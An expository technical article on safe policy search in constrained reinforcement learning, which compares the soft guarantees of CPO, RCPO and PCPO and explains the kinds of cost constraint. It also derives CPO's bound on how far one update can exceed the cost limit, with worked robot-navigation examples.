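# Safe policy search with soft constraint guarantees in high-dimensional reinforcement learning

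## Background: learning a policy under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. If it controls a machine near people or expensive equipment, some errors are unacceptable even during learning. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which records harm or risk. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within a set limit.

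*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented what it described as the first general-purpose algorithm for training neural networks under a cost limit with a guarantee at every update. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced a method that adjusts a penalty on cost during training, and *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced one that improves the reward first and then corrects the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) extended the penalty approach to agents that see only camera images, with an algorithm called Safe SLAC. None of the four methods rules out harmful actions altogether. Their guarantees are soft, which means they hold only on average, up to an error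 bound, or once training has converged.

### States, actions and returns

A wheeled robot might have to reach as many goal markers as it can on a floor scattered with hazards, while keeping its contacts with the hazards within a limit. Hogewind and colleagues trained simulated robots on tasks of this kind with a limit of 25 per episode, where an episode is one run from start to reset.

At each time step the robot is in a state $s$, a list of numbers such as its speed and the directions of nearby goals and hazards. It takes an action $a$, such as a pair of motor commands. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, and the robot receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$, perhaps 1 for reaching a goal. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution over starting states make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next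 state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy $\pi$ is the robot's rule for acting: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Running the policy produces a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is its total reward. Most of the theory uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which shrinks later rewards and keeps an endless sum finite. With $r_t$ as the reward at step $t$, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, an average over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces:

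$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Achiam and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.995, so a goal 200 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a goal reached at once.

Every algorithm also uses three other quantities. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the robot follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If the expected return from a junction is 10, but 12 if the robot turns left there and then follows $\pi$, turning left has an advantage of 2. The advantage in any state averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so a positive advantage means that an action is better than the policy's average in that state.

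### Policy search

A robot with continuous sensors has too many possible states to list in a table, so its policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The network takes the state as input and outputs the centre of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over motor commands. The robot draws its action at random from this distribution, which makes it try variations. Policy search means changing $\theta$ to increase $J$.

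The basic method is the policy gradient. As Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes it, training alternates between running the current policy to collect $N$ trajectories and using them to update the network. The algorithm estimates the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of each recorded action, with the help of a second network that predicts values, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$$

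Moving the parameters a small step in the direction $\hat{g}$ makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The method needs only samples, not knowledge of the probabilities $P$. But each policy generates the data for the next update, so one bad step can leave the robot circling in a corner, where it records nothing useful. Achiam and colleagues note that neural-network policies are prone to this kind of collapse.

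### Adding the cost

Nothing so far keeps the robot out of the hazards. The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP is an MDP with a cost function $C(s,a,s')$ and a cost limit $d$; there may be several costs, each with its own limit. For the robot, $C$ is 1 on every time step in contact with a hazard and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is 25. The cost return is the total cost over an episode. With $c_t$ as the cost at step $t$, its expected value has the same form as the expected return:

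$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right]$$

The constrained problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A policy is feasible if it meets the cost limit. The value, action value and advantage functions for cost are defined as they are for reward, with $C$ in place of $R$. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count this formulation among the most popular ways to write a safety constraint. They attribute its popularity to this shared structure, which lets methods built for returns be applied to costs.

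The meaning of the limit depends on whether cost is discounted. Hogewind and colleagues limit the plain sum, so a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 units of cost per episode. Achiam and colleagues discount cost as well as reward in their theory. With $\gamma$ at 0.995, a robot that touched a hazard on every step forever would have a cost return of only 200, and a late contact would count less toward the limit than an early one.

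The constraint limits a policy's expected cost return, so individual episodes can exceed the budget $d$. For example, a robot with a budget of 25 contacts per episode might have two routes: one through the hazards, with 20 goals and 60 contacts per episode, and a detour with 12 goals and 10 contacts. Only the detour fits the budget by itself. But a policy that picks the hazardous route with probability 0.3 averages exactly 25 contacts and 14.4 goals, and if these are the only two routes, it is the best feasible policy. It satisfies the constraint even though the robot makes 60 contacts in three out of ten episodes on average. Each contact is an unsafe event, but a constraint violation occurs only when a policy's expected cost return exceeds $d$.

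### Why a limit and not a fixed penalty

A simpler approach would keep the ordinary MDP and subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the robot maximises $R - \lambda C$ for a fixed weight $\lambda$. In the example, the hazardous route then scores $20 - 60\lambda$ and the detour scores $12 - 10\lambda$. The hazardous route scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 0.16, and the detour scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 0.16. At $\lambda = 0.16$, the two routes and every mixture of them tie, so no weight makes the mixture that uses the full budget the only optimal policy.

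A designer can't derive the threshold of 0.16 from the budget of 25. The threshold depends on the reward from each route, which is known only through training, and it changes as the robot improves. If the robot gets faster and collects 30 goals on the hazardous route with the same 60 contacts, the threshold rises to 0.36. A weight of 0.2, which used to keep the robot on the detour, is now too low to keep it out of the hazards. The designer then has to raise the weight but can leave the budget at 25.

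Achiam argues more generally that a designer cannot check before training which weight corresponds to a desired level of safety, and that even a weight that suits the finished policy does not keep the policies safe during training. Experiments by Tessler and colleagues also show that weights are hard to choose, since one that worked for one simulated robot could fail badly on another. Achiam adds that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost makes a system no safer in any useful sense. Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit can represent that point.

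Hogewind and colleagues allow that a single reward might in principle express everything a designer wants, but object that such a reward is hard to find in practice. Constraints also require someone to write a cost function. If it counts only contacts with hazards, the constraint does not protect a child who walks onto the floor. Achiam acknowledges the criticism that constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere, but conjectures that a rule such as not striking a human should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. The objection to penalties applies to those with fixed weights. Several algorithms for CMDPs use a penalty weight internally, called a Lagrange multiplier, but adjust it according to whether the cost is over the limit.

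### Why exact solution stops working

For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best feasible policy exactly. The trick is to solve for how the robot spends its time and to read the policy off afterwards. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the robot spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Expected return and expected cost return are both weighted sums of these shares:

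$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)C(s,a) \le d$$

Here $R(s,a)$ and $C(s,a)$ are averages over the next state. One more equation per state keeps the shares consistent with the way the world moves. With $\mu(s')$ as the probability of starting in $s'$, it reads

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

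The objective and constraints are linear in $x$, so a standard solver can find the optimum. In each state $s$, the policy then chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $x(s,a)$. For the two-route problem, this method would give the mixture with probability 0.3.

The method needs $P$, which a robot in an unfamiliar place does not know. It also needs one unknown for every pair of state and action. The simplest agent in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, a point mass, has a state of 9 numbers and an action of 2. Dividing the range of each number into ten coarse levels gives a billion states, a hundred actions and a hundred billion unknowns. Their four-legged "ant" robot has a state of 32 numbers, so the same grid would have $10^{32}$ states. This growth, called the curse of dimensionality, is the reason for using policy search instead, which gives up the guarantee of finding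 the optimum.

The problems this literature calls "high-dimensional" are therefore fairly modest in size. The table lists the tasks whose states are vectors, and the parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Agent | State | Action | Hidden layers | Policy parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 9 | 2 | 64, 32 | about 2,800 | Achiam and colleagues |
| Ant | 32 | 8 | 64, 32 | about 4,500 | Achiam and colleagues |
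| Humanoid | 102 | 10 | 64, 32 | about 9,000 | Achiam and colleagues |
| Traffic lights on a road grid | 156 | 4 | 16, 16 | about 2,900 | Yang and colleagues |
| Autonomous vehicles at a merge | 141 | 20 | 50, 25 | about 8,900 | Yang and colleagues |

Tessler and colleagues worked at a similar scale, with robots whose state holds five numbers per joint and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. All these networks are very small by present standards. Safe SLAC takes a much larger input, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The image also leaves out parts of the scene, such as a hazard behind the robot, so the agent has to infer the state from what it has seen before.

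### KL divergence, trust regions and TRPO

Policy search needs some control over how much the behaviour changes in one update. The distance between old and new parameters is a poor measure, because the same change in $\theta$ can leave one policy almost as it was and transform another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is the average, under $p$, of the logarithm of their ratio:

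$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. For two Gaussians with the same spread $\sigma$ and centres a distance $m$ apart, it equals $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Shifting a policy's average motor command by 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.005 if $\sigma = 1$ and 0.5 if $\sigma = 0.1$.

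A trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is at most some small $\delta$. It is needed because the exact gain from switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ depends on the advantages of the new actions in the states that $\pi'$ will visit, but the robot has recorded only the states that $\pi$ visits. Using the old states gives an estimate, called a surrogate, that is accurate for small policy changes and unreliable for large ones. For example, a robot that suddenly drives twice as fast will end up in places where it has no data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that keeping the action probabilities close to the old ones also keeps the visited states close. Achiam and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$, which for a single Gaussian motor command allows a typical shift of about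 0.14 standard deviations per update.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) turned this into the algorithm TRPO, on which both Achiam and colleagues and Yang and colleagues built. With $\pi_k$ as the current policy and $\rho_k$ as the distribution of states it visits, each update solves

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_k,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_k}\left[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)(s)\right] \le \delta$$

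The theory requires a bound on the divergence in every state. As a heuristic, TRPO bounds the average divergence across states instead, and in the experiments of *Trust Region Policy Optimization* the two constraints performed about equally well.

To solve the problem for a network, TRPO treats the objective as a straight line with slope $g$ near the current parameters, and the KL divergence as a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix $H$. The best step then has a closed form:

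$$\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k = s\,w, \qquad \text{where} \quad w = H^{-1}g \quad \text{and} \quad s = \sqrt{2\delta/(g^\top w)}$$

Here $w$ is the direction of the step, and $s$ scales it to reach the edge of the trust region.

The ant's policy has 4,500 parameters, so $H$ has about 20 million entries, and inverting it at every update would take a lot of computation. TRPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ from products of $H$ with vectors, without forming the inverse. Because the linear objective and quadratic divergence are approximations, a line search then shortens the step until the actual divergence is within $\delta$, as *Boosting Trust Region Policy Optimization by Normalizing Flows Policy* (2018) describes.

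TRPO does not account for cost. The obvious extension is to add the condition $J_C(\pi) \le d$ to its trust-region search, but checking that condition requires the expected cost return of a policy the robot has not yet run. Achiam and colleagues instead use a surrogate computed from the current policy's data, and the surrogate's error is one reason their guarantee is soft.

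## The kinds of safety guarantee and what each one promises

A safety guarantee has to specify what it limits, when the limit applies and how certain it is to hold. The limit can apply to the average cost, to the cost of the worst episodes or to every state. It may hold only after training converges, after every update up to some error, or for every policy the robot runs. It can hold in expectation, with a stated probability, or always. Researchers use the word "safe" for many combinations of these, so the guarantees of two "safe" algorithms may be very different.

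### What the guarantee limits

Suppose a robot is limited to an average cost of 25 per episode, with each time step of hazard contact counting as 1. Over 100 episodes, it touches no hazard in 95, but in each of the other 5 it drives into a hazard and stays there for 500 time steps. It makes 2,500 contacts in total, an average of exactly 25 per episode. If these frequencies are the policy's true probabilities, the policy is feasible, even though it fails badly in one episode in twenty. A policy with exactly 25 contacts in every episode has the same expected cost return, so a limit on the average does not distinguish between them.

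Other constraints tell them apart. Let $C(\tau) = c_0 + c_1 + \cdots$ be the undiscounted cost of one episode. A chance constraint limits how often an episode goes over budget:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(C(\tau) > d\right) \le \alpha$$

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) calls this a value-at-risk constraint, a term from finance. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the 95/5 policy satisfies it because exactly 5% of its episodes cost more than 25. The policy would still satisfy it if the bad episodes cost 5,000 each, since the constraint limits how often bad episodes happen, not how bad they are.

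Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of both. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes stay at or below. In the worst tenth of the 95/5 policy's episodes, half cost 500 and half cost nothing, so $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 250, ten times the limit.

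Some budgets have to hold in every episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A car that stays within its battery's capacity only on average will sometimes run out on the way. State-wise constraints are stricter still, because they apply at each time step and leave no budget to spread over the episode. The table shows each kind of constraint applied to the 95/5 policy.

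| What the constraint limits | Formula | Does the 95/5 policy satisfy it at $d = 25$? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d$ | Yes, exactly |
| Share of episodes over budget | $\mathbb{P}(C(\tau) > d) \le \alpha$ | Yes, if $\alpha$ is at least 0.05 |
| Average of the worst episodes | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha \le d$ | No, for any $\alpha$ below 1 |
| Cost of every episode | $\mathbb{P}(C(\tau) \le d) = 1$ | No |
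| Share of episodes with any unsafe event | $\mathbb{P}(c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$ | Yes, if $\alpha$ is at least 0.05 |
| Every time step | $\mathbb{P}(c_t = 0 \text{ for all } t) = 1$ | No |

A constraint on every time step can still limit only an average. Wachi and colleagues list a version that limits the expected cost $\mathbb{E}[c_t]$ at each step. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the 95/5 policy's contacts are spread evenly across those steps, its expected cost is 0.025 at every step, so it meets a per-step limit of 0.025. Wachi and colleagues add that constraints which must hold with certainty usually bring more safety but lower reward than constraints on averages.

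Real algorithms produce policies much like the invented one. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran trained policies for 100 episodes each on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. On one task, policies from three training runs of Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three quarters of the total cost. The policies also made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9. Three other algorithms had returns of about 25, but their average costs were around 50, twice the limit.

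### When the limit holds, and how certainly

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, separate two aims that they think researchers often conflate. In safe convergence only the final policy has to meet the constraints, which is enough if all training takes place in a simulator. In safe exploration every policy along the way has to meet them, as it must when a real robot learns near people. With $\pi_k$ as the policy after update $k$, the two aims are

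$$\lim_{k \to \infty} J_C(\pi_k) \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_C(\pi_k) \le d \;\text{ for every } k$$

Methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training aim for a final policy that meets the cost limit, but Achiam and colleagues point out that their intermediate policies may break it. The theory behind constrained policy optimization (CPO) offers a guarantee between meeting the limit only at the end and meeting it throughout training. After each update, $J_C(\pi_k) \le d + \varepsilon_k$, where $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the policy's expected cost, $d$ is the limit, and $\varepsilon_k$ is a bound on the error.

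Certainty is harder to pin down, because chance enters twice. The cost of an episode varies from run to run even under a fixed policy, and the policy itself depends on the data that the robot happened to collect. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, present an algorithm for safe exploration whose guarantee, given a starting set of safe policies and several other assumptions, has the form

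$$\mathbb{P}\left(J_C(\pi_n) \le d \;\text{ for every episode } n\right) \ge p$$

The probability $p$ accounts for randomness in the data, while $J_C$ is still an average over episodes. At a limit of 25, the robot could run the 95/5 policy throughout training without breaking this guarantee. "Zero violation" here means that no policy exceeds the limit on $J_C$, and any number of unsafe events can still occur.

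Researchers in control engineering usually start by defining safety at a single time step. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of both control and reinforcement learning, defines three levels of safety using a constraint function $c_k$ that is zero or negative when step $k$ is safe. For example, $c_k$ could be the required clearance from a hazard minus the actual distance.

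- Level III, hard: $c_k \le 0$ at every step.
- Level II, probabilistic: $\mathbb{P}(c_k \le 0) \ge p$ at every step.
- Level I, soft: the method only encourages safety. It may allow $c_k \le \epsilon$ and penalise the slack $\epsilon$, or limit only the expected total, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c_k\right] \le d$.

The Level II probability $p$ applies to each step rather than to the whole episode. With $p = 0.999$ and 1,000 steps per episode, a robot can average one unsafe step per episode. If the steps were independent, 63% of episodes would contain at least one. To guarantee that 95% of episodes are entirely safe, without assuming anything about how the steps are related, a designer needs $p = 0.99995$.

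Brunke and colleagues place reinforcement learning for CMDPs at Level I because it limits an expected total. This level is broad enough to include a small penalty with no theoretical support, and by the same definition it would include the guarantee of As and colleagues, which covers every policy the robot runs. The levels grade how well a method protects individual steps, and they give little indication of when in training the protection begins.

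### What an average limit implies about one episode

An expected-cost limit does imply something about single episodes, provided that costs are never negative. Take any threshold $a > 0$. Episodes that cost at least $a$ contribute at least $a$ times their probability to the average, and the rest contribute at least zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}\left(C(\tau) \ge a\right) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]}{a} \le \frac{d}{a}$$

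Markov's inequality bounds how often high-cost episodes can occur when the average cost is limited. With a limit of 25, at most 5% of episodes can have a cost of 500 or more, and at most half can have a cost of 50 or more. The average alone cannot support a tighter bound than 5%, because a policy with a cost of 500 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest meets the limit exactly.

At the limit of 25, the inequality gives only $\mathbb{P}(C(\tau) \ge 25) \le 1$, which is true of any policy. For example, a policy with 26 contacts in 96% of its episodes and none in the rest is feasible because it averages 24.96, even though it exceeds the limit in almost every episode.

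A designer can work backwards from the inequality to choose a $d$ that limits the fraction of high-cost episodes. A limit of $0.05 \times 25 = 1.25$ ensures that at most 5% of episodes have a cost of 25 or more. But it also excludes a policy that makes two contacts in every episode and never comes near 25. Wachi and colleagues give a related result, that the probability of visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number of contacts therefore keeps at least 99% of episodes free of contact.

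Discounting weakens this argument. With $\gamma = 0.995$, a contact at step 1,000 adds about 0.007 to the discounted cost return. A policy certain to hit a hazard at that step and no other would still satisfy a discounted limit of 0.01.

Knowing the spread of costs helps. Cantelli's inequality, which Tangri and Calliess use, bounds the upper tail from the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(C(\tau) \ge \mu + \lambda\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2} \quad \text{for } \lambda > 0$$

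If the average cost is 25 and the standard deviation is 10, the probability of an episode costing 500 or more is below 0.0005, about a hundredth of Markov's bound. But an ordinary CMDP does not limit the variance, so a designer cannot assume it is small.

### A limit of zero

If costs are never negative, an expected-cost limit of $d = 0$ in theory rules out unsafe events, because Markov's inequality then gives zero probability that an episode's cost reaches any positive threshold. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this equivalence to apply CMDP algorithms to tasks in which any cost is a catastrophe. The equivalence still holds with discounting, since every step keeps some positive weight. It would fail if costs could be negative, because credit for caution in one episode could offset a collision in another.

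A method with approximation error can't guarantee zero cost. If it guarantees only $J_C(\pi) \le d + \varepsilon$, then setting $d$ to zero still allows an expected cost of up to $\varepsilon$. A designer can allow for the error when the limit is 25 by aiming for 20, but can't aim below a limit of zero.

Sampling can also miss rare failures. If a policy collides in one episode out of 1,000, a batch of 50 episodes will contain no collision about 95% of the time. In those batches the estimated cost is zero, so the algorithm has no cost signal to correct the policy. The Gaussian policies common in this field also add some risk, because they give every range of motor commands a positive probability, including any that would steer the robot into a hazard.

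Wagner and colleagues trained CPO and nine other existing algorithms, including Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) and Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), with the cost limit set to zero. In a task where a simulated robot has to reach goals among many hazards, the average cost at the end of training was 9.3 for CPO, 12 for RCPO and 18 for PCPO. About 14% of CPO's episodes contained an unsafe event. Even with this remaining risk, none of the three earned a positive average reward. On an easier task, in which a one-legged robot has to keep below a speed limit, CPO reached zero cost and still earned a high reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the failures on harder tasks partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates from limited data.

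### The dispute over the word "guarantee"

Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in their abstract, but in their comparison with earlier work they write that CPO "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". The two claims differ because of the steps needed to turn the theory into a program.

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update with a penalty on policy change, large enough to cover the worst-case error of the surrogate. If the starting policy is feasible and the quantities in the update are exact, every later policy is feasible too. But this update may take very small steps, so CPO replaces the penalty with a trust region, and the expected cost return can then exceed the limit by a bounded amount. The experiments use an approximation of this trust-region update, with linear estimates of cost computed from a finite sample. Achiam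 and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can take a bad step and produce an infeasible policy. The guarantee that every policy stays feasible therefore applies only to the penalty-based update, which they did not run.

Later authors disagree about what CPO guarantees. Tangri and Calliess say it guarantees worst-case limits on violations during training, though they note that the bounds leave out errors from estimating costs and advantages. As and colleagues list CPO and RCPO among methods that "do not ensure the safety during learning". Wachi and colleagues say that CPO, RCPO and PCPO don't guarantee safety either during training or after convergence. Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise classes CPO as a soft-constraint method that doesn't guarantee the constraints will be satisfied. The exact CPO update does have a proven bound, so that description is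 fair only for the implementation, which the proof does not cover.

Some critics object to the expected-cost limit itself. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025), methods that constrain an expected total typically do not make individual trajectories safe during training. *CAPSULE* (2026) criticizes CPO and PCPO on the same grounds. Even a perfect implementation of CPO would not meet this objection, because it could still settle on the 95/5 policy. By contrast, As and colleagues accept the expected-cost limit and ask that every policy meet it exactly. Reducing CPO's error would bring it closer to their standard, but protecting individual episodes requires a different constraint.

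## The bound that limits how far one update can break the constraint

CPO's guarantee limits the error in its surrogate, the cost estimate made from the current policy's data. PCPO's guarantees depend on the same result, which Achiam and colleagues proved for both rewards and costs.

### How the surrogate goes wrong

Suppose a robot enters an alley in 10% of its episodes. On a quarter of these visits it takes a fast path and makes 40 hazard contacts, and on the rest it takes a careful path and makes none. A visit therefore averages 10 contacts, and the expected cost is 0.1 × 10 = 1 per episode. After an update, the robot enters the alley in 20% of episodes and takes the fast path on half of its visits, so the expected cost rises to 0.2 × 20 = 4.

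The surrogate gives 3. It adds 1 for the more frequent visits, at the old rate of 10 contacts each, and 1 for the faster driving, at the old frequency of visits. It leaves out the combined effect of the extra visits also being faster. This error is the product of the two changes, so it shrinks quickly as updates get smaller. If both changes were half as large, the error would be 0.25 instead of 1.

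### Deriving the bound

The derivation starts from an exact formula, the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let $\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. For a current policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

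Here $A_C^\pi$ is the cost advantage, which on average equals the cost of the action plus the discounted cost value of the next state, minus the cost value of the current state. In the discounted sum of these terms along a trajectory of $\pi'$, the cost value of every state after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This leaves the total discounted cost minus the cost value of the starting state, and the averages of these two quantities are $J_C(\pi')$ and $J_C(\pi)$.

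The robot has no data from $\pi'$, so the surrogate uses $\rho_\pi$ in place of $\rho_{\pi'}$. To bound the resulting error, let $\epsilon$ be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign:

$$\epsilon = \max_s \left|\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\right|$$

Shifting time from one state to another then changes the average advantage by at most $\epsilon$ per unit of difference between the two state distributions, so the error is at most $\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sum_s |\rho_{\pi'}(s) - \rho_\pi(s)|$.

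The next step relates this difference in states to the difference in actions. The total variation distance between the policies in state $s$ is $D_{TV}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi'(a|s) - \pi(a|s)|$, which runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_s |\rho_{\pi'}(s) - \rho_\pi(s)| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}\left[D_{TV}(s)\right]$$

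A different action changes where the robot goes next, and the effect can last for the rest of the run. Discounting limits that to an effective $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. Combining the results gives their Corollary 2:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi,\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right] + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}\left[D_{TV}(s)\right]$$

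This bound uses the average divergence over states the robot has already visited, whereas earlier bounds of this kind used the largest divergence in any state. The average is closer to what TRPO controls in practice. The corollary is a special case of the same paper's Theorem 1, which gives upper and lower bounds and allows any function of the state in place of the current policy's value function. Using the new policy's value function would eliminate the error, but finding that function for every candidate policy would take too much computation.

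Trust regions limit KL divergence, so the last step converts one distance into the other. Pinsker's inequality states that $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$ for any two distributions. If the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. CPO's update also requires the current cost return plus the surrogate change to stay within $d$. Substituting both conditions gives Proposition 2:

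$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The new policy's expected cost return can exceed the cost limit $d$ by at most the fraction on the right, which depends on the trust-region size $\delta$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the worst-state cost advantage $\epsilon$. By Proposition 1, if the current policy is feasible, one update can reduce the expected reward return by at most the same fraction, with $\epsilon$ computed from reward advantages instead of cost advantages.

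The permitted excess does not build up over training, because each update starts from the current policy's actual cost return. But a policy may be so far over the limit that no policy inside the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint. The update then has no solution, and Proposition 2 does not apply.

### What the bound allows in numbers

The table shows the excess for several settings, with costs between 0 and 1 per step. The largest possible cost return is then $1/(1-\gamma)$.

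| $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | $\epsilon$ | Permitted excess over $d$ | Largest possible cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 14 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 563 | 200 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound excludes nothing, because no policy's cost can exceed 100. The last row uses the $\gamma$ and $\delta$ from the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, whose cost limits were between 0.1 and 10. Reducing the excess to 1 in that row would require a $\delta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is about 300,000 times smaller than theirs.

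The table holds $\epsilon$ fixed, but $\epsilon$ also depends on the update. In a state where the policy does not change, the expected advantage is zero. If a smaller $\delta$ makes the changes in every state ten times smaller, $\epsilon$ falls about tenfold, and the excess in the third row is 1.4 instead of 14. However, the trust region limits only the average change, so a large change in one rarely visited state can keep $\epsilon$ high.

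The bound is more pessimistic for some tasks than for others. Suppose a robot has a small chance on each step of driving into a ditch, where it stays forever at a cost of 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an update that raises this chance from 0.0001 to 0.001 raises the expected cost return from 1.0 to 9.0. The surrogate gives 9.7, an error of 0.7, and Corollary 2 allows an error of up to 1.6. The factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ is reasonable here because the mistake is permanent. The error would be much smaller if the robot could get back on course within a few steps, but the bound does not account for recovery.

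Converting the bound to KL divergence loosens it far more in this example. The update's KL divergence is 0.0014, yet the KL form of the bound allows an error of 46. Pinsker's inequality is very loose when a rare action becomes several times more likely, but for a small shift in a Gaussian motor command it overstates the total variation by only about a quarter.

### The update that would keep every policy feasible

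The penalised update that Achiam and colleagues derived before CPO leaves no excess, because it reserves part of the cost budget for the surrogate's worst possible error:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] + \beta\sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)} \le d, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

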